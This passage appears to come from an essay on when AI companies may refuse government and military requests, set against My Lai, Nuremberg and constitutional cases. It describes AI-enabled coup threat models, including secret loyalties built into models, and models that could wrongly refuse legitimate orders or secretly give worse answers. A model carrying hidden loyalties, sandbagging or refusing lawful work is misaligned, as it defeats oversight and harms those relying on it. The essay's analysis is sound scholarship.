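An order is manifestly unlawful if a person of ordinary sense would know it was illegal. The best-known American case arose from the massacre at My Lai, a village in South Vietnam, on 16 March 1968. Lieutenant William Calley's platoon found only unarmed villagers there, and he and some of his men shot them. Calley said his captain had ordered him to kill everyone, which the captain denied. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people, and the Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973).

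The trial judge in *United States v. Calley* explained that a soldier is "a reasoning agent". Obeying an order is no excuse if the soldier knew it was unlawful, or if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Judge Quinn accepted that nobody can expect "a refined legal judgment" from a soldier in combat, but he thought an order to kill people who had already submitted was clearly unlawful. Chief Judge Darden dissented. He thought the test was too strict for combat, partly because training inclines some soldiers not to challenge their superiors. A company can't make the same argument, because its lawyers can study a request for weeks.

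At My Lai, James Dursi refused to shoot, and Robert Maples refused to give Calley his machine gun. Maples was more like a supplier, because he withheld a weapon someone else wanted to use. Calley fired into the villagers anyway, but few people would say Maples should have handed over the gun because keeping it made no difference. A company can therefore be right to refuse even if a competitor will take the contract.

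International law gives another reason to refuse. In 1950 a United Nations commission drew up principles from the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Under Principle IV, a government's order does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". Cassese, in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, notes that the tribunal held "men, not abstract entities" responsible for crimes under international law, and that Principle VII makes complicity a crime too. Executives and engineers are therefore responsible as individuals, and they nearly always have a choice, because nobody has ordered them to sell. In 1946 a British military court sentenced to death two executives whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS. The prosecution argued that they knew the SS was using it to kill people.

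Even someone who defers to elected governments on everything else can accept this ground, because no majority can make such an order lawful. In a Gallup poll, 79 percent of Americans disapproved of the verdict against Calley. But few orders are so clearly unlawful. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (2026), Dan Maurer, a former Army lawyer, points out that American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order. He discusses the 2025 American strikes on boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. Firing on shipwrecked survivors would be plainly illegal. Most legal experts thought the strikes themselves were illegal too, but a drone operator who isn't a lawyer might not see that. The Pentagon's manual, reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), lets troops presume that orders are lawful unless they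 know otherwise.

An AI company usually knows less about a military operation than the drone operator does. It may see a request to sort images of boats but not the order to attack them, and on a classified network it may see nothing. Soldiers are therefore the first to judge whether an order is manifestly unlawful, and a court may judge them afterwards. A company can refuse on this ground only if the request is plainly for a criminal purpose, or if the customer has committed such crimes before.

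### An order the company believes unconstitutional

American officials get their authority from the Constitution, so a president who exceeds that authority can't demand obedience merely because voters elected him. This is the best argument for a company refusing orders it believes are unconstitutional, as Altman promised to do. But sincere people disagree about what the Constitution requires, and a company may be most convinced by the reading that suits it.

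The Army doesn't let soldiers decide for themselves whether a mission is legal. In 1995 Michael New, an American soldier, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, arguing that the mission was illegal. In *United States v. New*, the military judge ruled that the mission and the uniform were lawful, and did not let New present evidence against the president's legal justification to the court-martial panel. The panel convicted him. A company has the same reason as the Army to want a judge to decide, even though it isn't subject to military discipline.

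Rawls thought citizens are responsible for their own interpretation of justice, and that no official reading, even a supreme court's, always binds them morally. He held that they must base their interpretation on the political principles behind the constitution, not on their own interests. The final court of appeal, he wrote, is "the electorate as a whole". But he also thought that, up to a point, a settled interpretation of the law is more important than a correct one.

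A company could respect both views by refusing until a court rules. If it lost, it would comply with any binding order and could give up government work if it still objected. A company that receives only a request, as the phone companies did in 2001, can insist on a binding order before it helps.

### An attack on elections or other checks on power

Officials have the right to decide because voters can remove them, so they can't use that right to prevent their own removal. Much of what they might try is already a crime. Under statutes that The Orders Project reprints, an officer who stations troops at a polling place can go to prison for up to five years, unless the troops are needed to repel armed enemies of the United States. On the same ground, a company can refuse to help with acts that are harder to prosecute, such as ignoring a court's ruling or tracking an opposition party's organisers.

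Another argument for refusing comes from history. A ruler who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and clerks to carry out his orders, and if enough of them refuse, he fails. After South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might have refused.

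Anthropic makes the same argument in its constitution for Claude. Illegitimate power grabs have needed the help of many people, and Anthropic wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. In judging legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those who hold power gained it fairly, remain subject to elections and courts, and act openly.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Forethought published. They describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power:

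- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear neutral.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Company executives could be the culprits in the last two cases, because they can tamper with a model's training or keep the best model for themselves. This strengthens the main objection to relying on AI refusals, which is that company leaders become the check. If a coup needs 10,000 soldiers, each of them has a chance to refuse, but if one company's model does their work, a single training decision affects every copy, and a few executives can reverse it. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) objects to letting decisions about bombing targets depend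 on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Forethought also thinks companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often prevent them from keeping any record of what users asked.

Davidson and colleagues propose checks on executives: clear rules against helping with coups, outside audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers of military AI, and a limit on how much of it any one person commands. In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law. An article in Lawfare contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen" and argues that AI agents working for the government should refuse to violate constitutional and criminal law. The model would then follow public rules instead of a company's values. But somebody would have to decide which laws the model must follow and how certain it must be before it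 refuses, and a ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law before giving the order.

Models could also refuse legitimate orders. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a school's desegregation despite the governor's resistance. A model trained never to help use soldiers inside the country would have refused to assist, although the troops were protecting students' constitutional rights. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that if a weapon is too dangerous to allow for disobedience, people should question whether to build it.

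Courts and election officials should judge whether someone is attacking the constitutional order, and a company should follow their decisions. If they don't have time to decide, or the country's leader ignores their decisions, the company and its staff have to judge for themselves, as the South Korean commanders did.

### A use the technology cannot perform reliably

A government has good reason to listen when a company warns that its product will fail, because the company has tested it. Reliability also matters legally. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and each new weapon needs a legal review before use, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. A weapon that can't tell a soldier from a farmer should fail that review, and reviewers may need the maker's test results to judge whether it can.

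But an unreliable model may still be better than the alternative. Suppose a model wrongly identifies 5 percent of targets, while exhausted human analysts get 10 percent wrong. Over 200 targets, the model would make 10 mistakes and the analysts 20, so refusing to supply the model would lead to 10 more mistakes. But if commanders used the model's speed to attack 1,000 targets, the model would make 50 mistakes. So the error rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to use a model.

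Engineers are better judges of how often the model fails, while officials are better judges of whether the risk is acceptable. Independent testers can check the engineers' results, which matters because a company might present a moral objection as a technical one to sound less presumptuous. The company could show good faith by announcing in advance which test results would make it drop its limit on the model's use.

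### A lawful use that is gravely wrong

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required American citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. Few people today would blame a blacksmith who refused to make chains for slave catchers, even though Congress had passed the law. Rawls thought a person's duty not to become "the agent of grave injustice" can outweigh the duty to obey. An AI developer might give the same reason for refusing to work on a surveillance programme that Congress has approved.

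Anyone who refuses a lawful request on moral grounds can claim to be like the blacksmith. His case is also unusually clear, because the people whom the law harmed most had no vote. On Christiano's account, a legislature has no authority to deny people equality in this way. A company has a much weaker case for refusing to comply with a decision that a fair democracy has reached after open debate.

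Only the company and its staff can judge whether to refuse on this ground, because the legislature and the courts have already allowed the use. Rawls believed pacifists were partly mistaken, but he thought a democracy should respect them because their protests alert citizens to wrongs that governments are prone to commit. A company's refusal could alert citizens in the same way. But a dominant supplier might deprive the army of a capability it can't replace, while a pacifist deprives it of one soldier. Refusing on this ground is therefore most defensible when other suppliers can do the work.

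### How to refuse

A company with a good reason to refuse can still refuse in a way that does harm. Meeting six conditions would reduce the harm and leave the government able to decide.

| Condition | Why | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| State limits before signing | Officials can bargain or buy elsewhere | Nobody could have foreseen the use |
| Give reasons in public | Voters and legislators can judge them | The reasons are classified |
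| Go to court first where possible | Neither side judges its own case | The request is plainly criminal, or the harm would be irreversible |
| Allow time to switch supplier | Soldiers may depend on the product | Continuing to help would itself be a serious crime |
| Do not sabotage the product | Users must be able to trust it | None |
| Accept losing the contract | The government may choose its suppliers | None, though the company may contest further punishment |

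Some of the advice that military lawyers give to soldiers is relevant to AI companies. The Orders Project's *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* suggests getting a doubtful order in writing and seeking legal advice, but complying in the meantime unless the order is clearly illegal. A company that hasn't signed a contract has no duty to comply while it waits for an answer, but one that has signed is closer to the soldier's position, especially if it accepted terms that cover the requested use.

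If the reasons for refusing are classified, the company can take them to an inspector general or to members of Congress who are cleared to hear them. A company doesn't always have to go to court before refusing. Rawls wrote that a soldier need not comply with "inherently evil commands" while waiting for an appeal, and a company shouldn't help kill prisoners while its lawyers prepare a case.

The rule against sabotage has no exception, because a model that secretly gave worse answers could kill soldiers who trusted it. Secrecy would also keep officials from answering the objection or finding another supplier. An open refusal avoids both problems. Anthropic draws a similar line for Claude, whose absolute prohibitions bar it from helping with certain acts but do not require it to stop other people from committing them.

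A company can accept that the Pentagon will buy elsewhere and still sue if officials try to ruin it. Rawls took a similar view of people who break the law. He wanted them to accept the legal consequences, but he did not expect them to agree that they deserved punishment, and he allowed them to contest the charge in court.

### Three requests

Reasonable people could agree on these conditions and still disagree about which grounds justify refusing. Someone who favors deference would have a company support any use that officials reasonably consider lawful, unless the request is plainly criminal, attacks the democratic process, or asks for something the product can't do. Someone more permissive would let the company refuse on any of the five grounds, as long as it does so properly.

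Suppose Congress has authorised a war, and the Pentagon wants a model to sort drone footage and suggest targets for officers to approve. The model works well, but the company's leaders think the war is a mistake. Someone who favours deference would say the company should supply the model, because voters and their representatives should decide whether a war is worth fighting. Someone more permissive about refusal would let the company turn down a new contract, but not withdraw during the fighting.

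The company's reason for opposing the war also matters. Rawls would let a citizen refuse to fight for a country that seeks only economic advantage or national power. A company that thinks the war is just but likely to fail has a much weaker reason to refuse. Even a reader who favors deference would let the company refuse if officers asked its model to find shipwrecked survivors to kill.

In the second request, an intelligence agency has bought a year of location and browsing records on everyone in a state. It wants a model to search all the records for signs of contact with foreign spies. The agency's lawyers consider this legal, but no court has ruled on it and Congress has never voted on it. The deferential reader would want the company to ask for the legal opinion in writing, raise its objections with the congressional intelligence committees, and then help unless a court or Congress stops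 the programme. The permissive reader would want it to refuse until a court or Congress approves.

The deferential and permissive readers disagree about what should happen while the law is uncertain. The deferential reader would let the programme run until someone stops it, which is unlikely if hardly anyone knows about it. The permissive reader would make officials seek approval first, and a real spy might escape in the meantime. The permissive position is stronger here because Congress can end the delay by voting, whereas officials may already have copied and used the results of a search by the time a court finds it illegal. If the agency wanted a list of protest organisers instead of spies, the deferential reader should also refuse, because the programme would then threaten a check on power.

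If Congress debated the search for spies and clearly authorised it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law, the deferential reader would say the company should help. The permissive reader would still let it decline, but the company would be relying on its own values.

The third request comes from a president who has lost an election. Courts in several states have found no evidence of fraud, but he refuses to leave office. He wants a model to choose ballots to discard, draft orders to seize voting machines, and identify officials who might resist. *(Un)Lawful Orders* (Ghiotto, 2024) describes a hypothetical president in this position who declares an insurrection and orders the military to kill his opponent.

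Both readers would want the company to refuse. The deferential reader has an especially strong reason, since she defers to officials only because voters chose them, and this president is trying to overrule the voters. The courts have already ruled on who won, so the company doesn't have to decide that for itself.

The readers might disagree about what else the company should do. The deferential reader would want it to block these tasks and inform Congress and the courts, but keep supplying unrelated services such as missile defence. The permissive reader might want it to cut off every agency that is helping the president, without the usual time to switch suppliers, because he could use that time to finish what they are helping him do.

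The request would be harder to judge if it came a month earlier, while the courts were still hearing the president's lawsuits. Suppose the Justice Department asked the model to find duplicate voter registrations in a close state. Looking for errors is legitimate, but officials could use the results to support a false claim of fraud. The deferential reader would provide the analysis and let the courts decide what it proves. The permissive reader might refuse if the president had already said he would ignore the courts' rulings.
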